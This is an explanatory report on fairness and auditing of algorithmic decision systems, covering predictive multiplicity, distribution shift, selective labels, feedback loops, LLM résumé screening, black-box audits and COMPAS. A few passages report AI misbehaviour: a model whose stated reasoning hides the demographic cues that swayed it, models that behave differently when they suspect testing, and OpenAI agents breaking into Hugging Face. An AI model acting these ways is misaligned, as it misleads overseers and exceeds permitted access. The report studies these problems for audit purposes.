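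Lee and colleagues give two possible explanations but can't distinguish between them from their experiment. The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but ignored modest differences. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the scores only to help them decide which files needed attention. Rotterdam, by contrast, took its fraud cases from the top tenth of its list, so a different model could have directly changed whom the city investigated.

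### Is an arbitrary decision a wrong?

Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas have written of a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase that *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses for the case of a borrower refused by one model whom an equally accurate model would approve. The borrower's complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. The bank's model refused this borrower, and an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.
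2. The bank had no reason to prefer the model it used.
3. The refusal therefore depends on an accident, such as a random seed.
4. Refusing someone an important opportunity because of an accident wrongs that person.
5. So the bank wronged this borrower.

The first premise is factual and will be true of only some people. In Catalonia, the 78 models disagreed about roughly 30% of people. The third premise also requires the score to affect the decision, which it may not have done in the admissions experiment.

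Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, reject the fourth premise. They think "arbitrary" most plausibly means that a decision fails to serve the bank's own aims, such as making money. But a bank has no duty to its applicants to pursue profit efficiently. It wrongs them if it discriminates by race, and may wrong them if it breaks a promise about its criteria, but neither wrong depends on the decisions being arbitrary. People often regard lotteries as fair, although there is no reason why one person is chosen over another.

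The objection that the bank should treat like cases alike is also a complaint about inefficiency. Creel and Hellman argue that two people are alike only with respect to some purpose, such as finding borrowers who will repay. A model that treats two equally good borrowers differently serves that purpose less well than it could.

Creel and Hellman do see a moral problem when many organisations use the same model, or models trained on the same data. One employer's odd preference keeps an applicant out of one job, and other employers will have different preferences. If they all use the same tool, it can shut a qualified person out of a whole field. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule doesn't have. They suggest picking a model at random from the near-best ones for each decision, so that different employers sometimes reach different results.

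Their argument is about employers and lenders, and it is weaker for public services and medicine. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment, which would make the fourth premise true for them. A prisoner or welfare recipient can't go to a competing agency, so even a model used by a single public body can exclude someone completely. Drawing models at random would not help much there, since a prisoner could be denied parole because of one unlucky draw.

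### Choosing a less discriminatory model

Predictive multiplicity also lets an organisation choose, from many equally accurate models, the one that treats groups most equally, with little or no loss of accuracy. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the term *fairness multiplicity* for cases where near-best models satisfy a fairness measure to different degrees.

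D'Amour and colleagues found large differences of this kind in language models that rate how similar two sentences are. They trained 100 versions with different random seeds. For each occupation, they measured how much closer a version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". The correlation between this difference and the real share of women in the occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. This correlation was only weakly related to accuracy, so a builder could have picked a version with weaker stereotypes and lost almost no accuracy.

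The Catalan search narrowed the gaps in error rates much less for new people than the training data suggested. In the training data, the false positive rates of the most accurate models differed by an average of 30 percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, and using the lowest score from the 78 models reduced this gap to 14 points. Among people released in 2019, the most accurate models already had an average gap of only 2.5 points, which fell to 0.5, while the gap in false negative rates stayed at 5.9 points. In other settings, a fairness constraint can even make decisions more arbitrary.

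Small groups make it harder to tell which model is fairer. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to identify skin conditions and found that accuracy on some skin types varied considerably from model to model. For three of the four skin types they tested, chance alone could explain the variation. If an organisation picks the model with the smallest gap between groups, that gap may be small only by chance, so the organisation needs to measure it again on people whose data wasn't used to choose the model.

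## Why a tested system behaves differently in use

When an organisation tests a tool on new people, the gap it measures between groups can still change once the tool is in use. One reason is underspecification, which means that models with the same test results can handle unfamiliar cases differently. A test can also mislead when there is only one model. The tool may be used on different people from those in the test, or the organisation may see outcomes for only some of the people it is used on. The tool's predictions may change those outcomes, and real inputs may contain details that the testers left out.

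### New people, new gaps

*Population shift* means that the joint distribution of features and outcomes, P(X, Y), differs between the population an organisation trained and tested a model on and the one it uses the model on. Patients at a new hospital may be older, have a disease less often or have scans from a different machine. A lower base rate alone can produce far more wrong flags than an organisation expected, as it would if the organisation tested the tool from the earlier example on people like group A and then used it on people like group B.

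Fairness can change too. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or the absence of any problem. They measured fairness by comparing the share of ill patients that a model missed in each group. In ordinary models the gap between age groups could reach 30 percentage points. Several corrections narrowed the gaps on other Boston X-rays with little loss of accuracy. These included rebalancing the training data and removing traces of age, sex and race from the model's internal representation of an image.

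Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, they compared each model's fairness gap in Boston with its gap at the new sites. The correlation was negative in five, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak.

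An uncorrected model shows where a new gap can come from. It was a model for recognising normal X-rays, trained on images from Stanford, and there it wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. On the Boston images the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. In general:

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

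A correction at the original hospital deals only with the first term. The other two depend on the new hospital, which often can't measure them. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that a hospital adopting a model needs a new fairness audit but usually has no expert diagnoses to check the model against.

Yang and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to choose the model whose internal representation revealed least about patients' demographics. On average, this gave smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The remedy may not work everywhere, since *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias. A follow-up on heart scans, *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025),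 found that rebalancing the training data narrowed the gap between ethnic groups on the original hospital's data but not on outside data. This is weak evidence that rebalancing fails on outside data, because the uncorrected model had no significant gap there.

Developers often don't test a model at a centre that supplied none of its training data. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 27 included such a test. Accuracy in those tests fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Only 11 of the 78 studies compared results by the mother's characteristics, and five of those 11 found accuracy gaps of more than five points.

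### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank sees the features X of every loan applicant, but it sees the outcome Y, whether the applicant repays, only for those it accepts. Its records therefore describe P(X, Y | accepted) rather than P(X, Y) for all applicants. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. Courts have the same problem with bail because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released.

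*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the problem with data from an unusual experiment in Spain, where the online lender Monedo granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants first. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo had accepted after scoring. Most lenders can't make this comparison because they have repayment data only for borrowers they accepted after scoring.

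A lender that tests a new model only on accepted borrowers can badly misjudge it. Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on some accepted borrowers and estimated its AUC on others. The estimate typically missed the AUC on the unscored loans by about 0.12, a large error. They then added rejected applicants to the test, drew each one's outcome at random using an earlier model's score as the chance of default, and averaged the results over many draws. The typical error fell to 0.011. This method needs reasonable scores for people the lender has never accepted, but in simulations even rather poor scores worked better than leaving rejected applicants out.

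Guessing the missing outcomes helped much less with training. The researchers' best method reduced the share of bad loans among the applicants a model would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%.

Collecting more data through the same model may not help either, because a bank that wrongly rejects someone never gets the evidence of its mistake. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that this can take a model as far as possible from the right answer. In their example every applicant would repay:

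1. Type 1 makes up 10% of applicants and type 2 makes up 90%. The model has a single adjustable number θ, between 0 and some limit B. It estimates the chance of repayment as σ(θ) for type 1 and σ(−θ) for type 2, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).
2. The bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance is at least 50%. At θ = 0 both types get exactly 50%, so everyone receives a loan.
3. If θ starts even slightly above 0, type 2 falls below 50% and the bank lends only to type 1.
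4. All the type 1 borrowers repay. The bank retrains on them, and the best fit to their records is the highest possible θ, which is B. Type 2's estimated chance of repayment falls further.

If the bank could see everyone's outcome, retraining would return θ to 0. The example relies on a very rigid model that can't rate both types highly, but a more flexible model would still need data on type 2, which the bank has stopped collecting. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst plausible outcomes for rejected applicants. In a simulated loan market, this did almost as well as training on everyone's actual outcomes.

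Selective labels also limit which kinds of unfairness an organisation can detect. As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, a lender can directly compare groups' selection rates but not their error rates. If a bank turns away good applicants from one group more often than from another, its repayment records do not show this.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because of a high risk score, and the high rate makes default more likely.

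They write D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results when an organisation uses model θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on that distribution:

PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

A normal held-out test measures a model's error on people whose outcomes arose under an earlier model or no model at all. The error can be different once the new model is in use, because its decisions can change people's outcomes.

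To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose a bank has equal numbers of risky and safe applicants. At the standard interest rate, 60% of the risky applicants and 40% of the safe ones default. The bank then sets interest rates by score. Each percentage point of score above 50 raises the chance of default by 0.2 percentage points, and each point below 50 lowers it by the same amount.

The first model, trained on old loans, gives risky applicants a score of 60%. The bank then charges them a higher interest rate, which raises their default rate to 62%. The bank retrains the model, which now scores them at 62%, and the default rate rises to 62.4%. Another round raises it to 62.48%, and it eventually levels off at 62.5%. The score then matches the default rate and retraining no longer changes it, so the model is *performatively stable*. But the score is correct partly because the bank's response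 to it causes defaults.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk. In this example, giving risky applicants a score of 66.7% and safe ones 33.3% produces a slightly smaller average squared error than the stable model (0.2333 against 0.2344), although only 63.3% of the risky applicants then default. The exaggerated scores push default rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A bank that cared only about predictive accuracy would therefore prefer a model that causes more defaults among risky applicants.

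Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if outcomes react weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably curved and smooth. If outcomes react too strongly, retraining may never settle. It can also settle on a very bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

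### Patrols that follow past patrols

Predictive policing combines performative prediction with selective labels. A program assigns patrols based on recorded crime, and the patrols record crime where they go. Suppose two districts have the same true crime rate, but past patrols have recorded 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. Each round, the city sends out 100 patrols, and one in ten records a crime, whichever district it visits. The table compares two ways of assigning the patrols.

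| | Patrols in proportion to recorded crime | | All patrols to the district with more recorded crime | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Total recorded, A and B | A's share | Total recorded, A and B | A's share |
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| Round 1 | 66 and 44 | 60% | 70 and 40 | 64% |
| Round 2 | 72 and 48 | 60% | 80 and 40 | 67% |
| Round 3 | 78 and 52 | 60% | 90 and 40 | 69% |

Under the first policy, the original imbalance persists, and the new records seem to confirm it. Under the second, no patrol visits B again, and A's share of the records approaches 100%.

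*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the first policy with chance included. Each day, one officer visits one district, chosen at random with a probability equal to that district's share of recorded crime. The paper shows that when true crime is equal across districts, A's share of recorded crime settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. If A starts with 60 recorded crimes and the other district with 40, A's share settles between about 50% and 70% in 95% of cases.

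If the districts differ even slightly, the loop runs away. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Dividing patrols in proportion to true crime would give B 52.4% of them. But once B has 52.4% of the records, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from B is:

0.524 × 0.11 ÷ (0.524 × 0.11 + 0.476 × 0.10) = 54.8%

B's share therefore tends to keep growing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually approaches 100%.

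Residents' crime reports weaken this effect because they come from both districts wherever the police are. If the program gives equal weight to residents' reports and patrols' discoveries, and both reflect actual crime, B's long-run share under the researchers' formula is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. The runaway result therefore applies mainly to offences that residents seldom report, probably including drug offences. Ensign and colleagues describe a 2016 simulation of drug policing in Oakland by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, in which the commercial program PredPol kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. Neither study measured the effect in a real police force, and the two-district model leaves out any crime that patrols deter.

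### Simple tests of hiring models

Employers increasingly use language models to screen job applications. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which supplies screening software to most of the largest American firms, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. A common way to test for such discrimination is to submit the same résumé under different names and compare the decisions.

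Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model can pass this test and fail a more realistic version. They asked models whether to interview candidates, always instructing them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, interview rates hardly differed by race or sex. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the prompt included Meta's details and asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. For a smaller model, Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The models also favoured women over men, though usually by less.

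The effect was hard to predict from the prompt. Asking the leading models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The models' explanations didn't reveal the problem either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but never mentioned race or sex in its reasoning.

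In models whose internals they could access, Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by neutralising the internal signals associated with race and sex. Their test was still simpler than real hiring, since most prompts had no detailed job description.

These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear racial gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or sex. So an employer's audit can become outdated when its supplier switches models. But Gao and colleagues used a single plain prompt, and Karvonen and Marks found no bias with a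 plain prompt until they added the company details.

Testing only for name bias also misses other arbitrary influences. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias by name, but when a model had to choose between two résumés, their order significantly affected its choice. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 AI models write applications and nine judge them. The judges consistently preferred some models' applications to others', regardless of the candidate's quality, and also favoured their own. An applicant's chances may therefore depend on which AI tool they can afford or happen to use.

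Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which Anthropic (November 2026) says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### What trials and monitoring can catch

An organisation may not need to foresee all these problems if it introduces a tool in stages and watches the results. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends starting with a *silent trial*, in which the model makes predictions about real patients but staff don't see them. This is a good way to detect population shift, because the patients are the hospital's own and the predictions can't affect their treatment. An employer could similarly run real applications through a screening model under several names before relying on its output.

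A silent trial, in which nobody acts on the predictions, can't show what happens when people do. Testing that takes a live pilot, such as the one Amsterdam ran for its welfare model, Smart Check. Even then, an organisation that tracks only accuracy can mistake a harmful model for a good one. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a medical model can harm patients and still have a good AUC. If doctors give less treatment to patients with a poor predicted chance of survival, more of those patients die, and the predictions look accurate.

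A useful model can appear inaccurate because people act on its predictions. Suppose it correctly identifies 100 patients with a 30% risk of infection, and preventive treatment then protects 20 of the 30 who would have fallen ill. Only 10 of the 100 become infected, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk threefold. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this distortion grows as the treatment becomes more successful.

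Monitoring can also be slow. The Catalan prison score predicts returns to prison within five years, so its full error rates for any group of released prisoners can't be known until five years after their release. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome for warning signs, such as survival after five days for a model that predicts survival after 30. This helps only if the early outcome goes wrong for the same reasons as the later one.

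Random choice solves several of these problems. A lender can approve a few applicants at random, as Monedo in effect did, and police can send some patrols to random districts. A hospital can withhold the predictions for randomly chosen patients and compare how they fare. Each method has a drawback. Two thirds of Monedo's unscored loans went bad, and patients without a prediction may get worse care. A court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random to check its risk score, but researchers can learn something from the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges.

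Without such a comparison, monitoring can't show how rejected applicants would have done or whether the predictions are causing the outcomes they forecast. Even a randomised trial can't reveal a gap that nobody thinks to measure. An employer that compared interview rates by race and sex every month would still not notice that its screening model favoured applicants who used a particular AI model to write their letters.

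## What an outsider can learn from a hidden system

An employer can test its own screening model as often as it likes, but a rejected applicant, journalist or regulator has only what the employer reveals, and may not understand the model even after seeing it.

### Three kinds of opacity

In the 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell named three causes of opacity in algorithms: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of learned models.

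An organisation may keep its formula, its data or both secret from outsiders. A company may want to hide them from competitors, and an agency may want to hide them from the people it investigates. Disclosure, whether voluntary or ordered by a court, removes this kind of opacity.

People who can't read code can't learn from it how a system works, even if they can get it. This group probably includes most defendants, judges and officials who buy such tools. Teaching more people to read code would help, but slowly. Until then, those who can't read it depend on experts, such as the journalists who ran Rotterdam's model.

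The size and form of a learned model, such as Rotterdam's 500 decision trees, can keep even its builders from understanding its logic. Strandburg (2019) notes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that even simple functions are hard to grasp when they have many features. Officials writing an ordinary rule can read it and imagine cases where it would go wrong. With a learned rule, they can check the training data, features, label and test results, but Strandburg argues that this is not equivalent to checking the rule's logic. Publishing the model doesn't solve this problem, and developers often pass over simpler models that would because complicated ones fit the training data better.

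### Does secrecy prevent gaming?

Organisations often defend secrecy by saying that people would game a public formula. The US tax agency, for instance, keeps secret both the formula that selects tax returns for audit and the scores it produces. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

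1. The model relies on a weak proxy, a feature only loosely tied to what the organisation cares about.
2. People can change the feature.
3. The change is worth its cost, counting every other feature that they would have to change with it.
4. The change improves the score without making the person more deserving of a good decision.

A shop that prefers tall applicants for stacking shelves can safely say so, because nobody can grow taller to get the job. A lender can reveal that it rewards paying debts on time, because borrowers who respond by paying on time become safer. But a software company that picks programmers by their subscriptions to computer magazines has a reason to keep this secret, because a subscription is cheap and is weak evidence of programming skill. The company could instead use grades in programming courses, which are harder to fake, and disclose that it does.

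The conditions apply separately to each thing an organisation might disclose. It can normally publish the label, which is the outcome it has chosen to predict, since applicants can't change that choice. The label is one of the most useful facts for the public, who can object, for example, that a model predicts arrests when the court cares about violent crime. Listing the features without their weights is often safe too, and banks already do this.

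The Dutch student-grant checks, which looked for students falsely claiming to live away from their parents, show how the test works. Students couldn't change their age, and few would have changed their course to avoid an inspection. But a cheat who knew how the system scored distance from the parents' home could have registered at an address that scored better. The agency therefore had some reason to hide how it scored distance, but little reason to hide how it scored the other factors.

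Cofone and Strandburg argue from examples and game theory, and don't measure how much gaming follows a disclosure. People will often have to guess whether a change is worth making. Cofone and Strandburg also warn that an organisation may exaggerate the danger to hide a weak proxy or a bias. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, is more worried about gaming, and about leaks of personal data and trade secrets. He would give full details only to oversight bodies. Neither position justifies hiding a model from its regulator.

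### Learning a rule from its answers

Someone who can submit cases and see the results can learn about a system without seeing its formula. In such a *black-box audit*, the auditor can change one input and compare the results, as Lighthouse Reports did with language skills in Rotterdam. The auditor can also send matched pairs, like the résumés under different names in the hiring tests, or collect many results and train a new model to reproduce them. De Laat calls this kind of work labour-intensive and limited in what it can reveal. Auditing is harder still when the auditor can't choose the inputs. A journalist can't submit invented people to a city's welfare system, and has to rely on decisions about real people.

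If the formula is simple, a few answers are enough. Suppose a lender reports a score that adds up points for ten features:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

An application with every feature set to zero gets a score of b. Raising the first feature by one unit changes the score by w₁, and the other weights can be found the same way, so 11 applications recover the whole formula. This also works if the lender reports a probability p from a logistic model, a common type in credit scoring, because log(p/(1 − p)) is a sum of the same form.

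If the lender says only yes or no, the auditor can look for borderline cases. The auditor starts with one approved and one refused application, submits the case halfway between them, then repeats this with whichever half contains the cut-off. Ten steps narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. Ten suitable borderline cases are enough to work out the relative weights of the ten features, and finding them takes roughly 100 applications if the features can take any value.

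Interactions between features make the task much larger. The table shows how many numbers an auditor would have to recover for a score with 315 yes-or-no features, as many as Rotterdam had. Recovering each number takes at least one query.

| What the score may contain | Numbers to recover |
|---|---|
| Separate points for each feature | 316 |
| Also points for each pair of features | 49,771 |
| Also points for each set of three | 5,209,576 |

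Rotterdam's trees could combine up to nine features. They contained at most 255,500 questions, far fewer than the possible combinations, but an outsider wouldn't know which questions they contained. Changing one input at a time can also miss an interaction completely. If a model flags people under 27 only when they live alone, an auditor who starts with a 40-year-old living with a partner will see no effect from changing only the age or only the household.

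Choosing queries cleverly helps only up to a point. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that the minimum number of queries grows with the complexity of the comparisons the auditor is trying to learn, even if the auditor picks each query after seeing the earlier answers. But an auditor often wants to know only the gap between two groups' selection rates, and doesn't need to learn the whole model for that. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) studies how to estimate this gap with few queries when the auditor knows what type of model the company uses.

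### A copy can have the wrong reasons

A model trained to copy a system's decisions can predict new ones well and still use a different rule. Suppose a lender refuses people with a short credit history, and an auditor has 1,000 of its decisions but knows only the applicants' ages. Most young applicants have short histories and most older ones have long ones, so a model that refuses young people might match 950 of the decisions. The auditor could dismiss the other 50, about people such as a 60-year-old who recently moved to the country, as random errors and wrongly conclude that the lender bases its decisions on age.

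An auditor who can submit invented applicants can find out whether a system relies on age or credit history by changing age while keeping credit history fixed. An auditor who has only past decisions may be unable to tell, because too few real applicants have unusual combinations of the two. This is another case of predictive multiplicity, in which different models fit the same data about equally well.

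Even a perfect copy doesn't show why the builder chose the label, where the training data came from, or whether the original reached its answers in an acceptable way. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning.

The reasons behind a score matter to people who have to combine it with other information. Strandburg argues that a judge can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit without knowing how legislators chose it, but can't sensibly depart from a recommended sentence without knowing its basis. If a defendant has just finished drug treatment, for example, the judge needs to know whether the recommendation already reflects that.

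### How many answers an audit needs

Measuring a gap between two groups is a sampling problem. If an auditor submits n random cases from each group, and the true selection rates are p₁ and p₂, the margin of error on the gap is about:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

About 95% of such audits will measure a gap within this distance of the true one. For selection rates near one half, the formula gives:

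| Queries per group | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 percentage points |
| 400 | 6.9 points |
| 1,600 | 3.5 points |
| 19,208 | 1.0 point |

If an audit with 400 queries per group finds a five-point gap, the true gap could still be zero. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries.

An audit needs many more queries when it compares subgroups. Two sexes and seven ethnic categories make 14 groups, and comparing each pair with a margin of error of one percentage point takes about 269,000 queries. The 14 groups form 91 pairs, so even if the model treated all the groups equally, an auditor who tested each pair at the usual 5% level would expect four or five false alarms. A standard correction for this raises the requirement to about 60,000 queries per group, or more than 800,000 in total.

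When an auditor relies on real applicants, the size of the smallest group limits the audit. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, an employer needs about 960,000 applications to get 19,208 from that group.

Low selection rates also make disparities harder to detect. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer accepts 50% of one group, the other group's rate can fall to 40% under the rule, a gap of ten points that an auditor can usually detect with 400 queries per group. If the employer accepts 4%, the limit is 3.2%, a gap of only 0.8 points, while the margin of error with 400 queries per group is 2.6 points. The auditor needs about 4,200 queries per group just to shrink the margin to the size of the gap.

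Matched pairs need far fewer queries because the two applicants differ only in the tested signal, such as a name. If changing the name changes the decision in 4% of pairs, about 1,500 pairs give a margin of error of one percentage point. But this measures only the effect of the name. A model that ignores names and penalises certain postcodes would pass the test, even if it accepted far fewer people from one ethnic group.

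### The attempt to reconstruct COMPAS

American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The company behind it, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the weights secret. After Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole, he found an error in his COMPAS form. He had no remedy because, without the weights, he couldn't show that the error had changed his score.

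Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out the formula from public records in Broward County, Florida. They couldn't submit invented defendants, but they had real people's scores and a guide for practitioners that gave the general form of the violence score:

score = −w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × vocation and education + w × history of noncompliance

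Each w stands for a different secret weight. The last three terms are *subscales*, which combine answers to several questions. The researchers had most of the information on criminal history, but none of the 12 answers on work and education, and none of the 10 on drug use that feed into a separate score for general reoffending. They proceeded as follows:

1. They assumed that COMPAS adds up its inputs, and that only the two age terms can lower a score.
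2. Someone with no criminal record whose first arrest is the current one should then have the lowest possible score for their age, provided their other answers are also the least risky.
3. The lowest scores at each age therefore show the effect of age alone. According to the guide, they should lie on a straight line.
4. The line was curved. Rudin, Wang and Coker's 2018 preprint, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, estimates that the violence score falls by about 0.93 between ages 20 and 30, but by only 0.25 between 55 and 65.
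5. They subtracted the age curve and tested whether criminal history or race could explain what remained.

Adding race to Rudin and colleagues' best model of the general COMPAS score reduced its typical error only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506. They inferred that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. The news organisation ProPublica had reported the opposite, but Rudin and colleagues argue that its analysis assumed the wrong form for the effect of age. Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the general score.

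*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) responds to several objections from Northpointe. The company called the formula in its guide an informal description and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. The researchers took this as a sign that they were right about the curve. Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the link with criminal history became somewhat clearer, so counting charges had probably made it look weaker than it was.

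Another dispute was over the number of inputs. The researchers had written that COMPAS uses 137 variables, but they accept that the violence score uses at most 26. equivant wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, an earlier reply to a different paper, that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the 137 variables are for assessing people's needs. The company may be counting each subscale as one input.

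The age curve is the best-supported finding, since it appears directly in the scores and Northpointe did not deny it. The conclusions about race and criminal history are weaker because the researchers lacked many of the answers. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses.

An earlier reconstruction by Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin had the same difficulty. They attributed roughly 60% of the violence score to age, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018). Rudin and colleagues object that their models were linear and lacked many of the survey answers. If younger defendants also tend to give riskier answers about work, for example, such a model will wrongly attribute the effect of those answers to age.

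When a system predicts reoffending, secrecy may protect very little. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which short rules based on age and past crimes predicted it as well as complicated models did. A court could publish such a rule, and a defendant could check the score by hand.

### What more access adds

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. Each of the first three includes the one before it, while *outside-the-box* access is separate.

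| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Comparing groups and searching for bad answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | More efficient searches |
| White-box | Weights, internal signals and the ability to retrain the model | Studying how it reaches an answer and finding rare failures |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Tracing a problem to the data or to a design choice |

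Authors use terms such as "white-box access" differently, so an audit report needs to list what the auditor saw. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), for example, counts training data as part of white-box access.

In Rotterdam, an outsider could have learned from queries alone that younger people scored higher. They would have needed the training data to see how few young people it contained, and an explanation of the labels to know that they included honest mistakes. Lighthouse Reports couldn't calculate error rates because it didn't have the labels. A table of outcomes would have been more useful than the weights for that calculation.

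In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured such trade-offs by training small neural networks as auditors and varying their access, number of queries and size. For estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions, more queries and larger auditors helped more than access to the model's internals. For detecting whether a developer had reported a model's real answer, internal access was decisive. They suggest that when a company refuses to open its model, auditors could negotiate for more queries or computing power instead.

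The fairness experiment was easier than a real audit. The models had only five inputs, and the auditors learned from 1,155 similar models whose true gaps were known. An auditor of a single bank has no such collection.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because a system's outputs are concrete evidence about that system, while a document may describe it wrongly. The COMPAS guide is an example of such a document. This argument holds only if the company gives auditors the same outputs it gives everyone else.

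External researchers often have only black-box access to AI systems, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that companies are restricting access further as competition grows. For the most advanced systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation on training.

Even serious incidents haven't given outsiders much more access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report.

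### What the law gives auditors

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often candidates are selected, or how often they score above the median, by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two. The law doesn't entitle the auditor to the tool's weights or training data, doesn't require a comparison of error rates, and doesn't limit the gap between groups.

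New York City's law on automated hiring tools covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found published audits from 18. The others may have broken the law or may not have used a covered tool, and an outsider can't tell which. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

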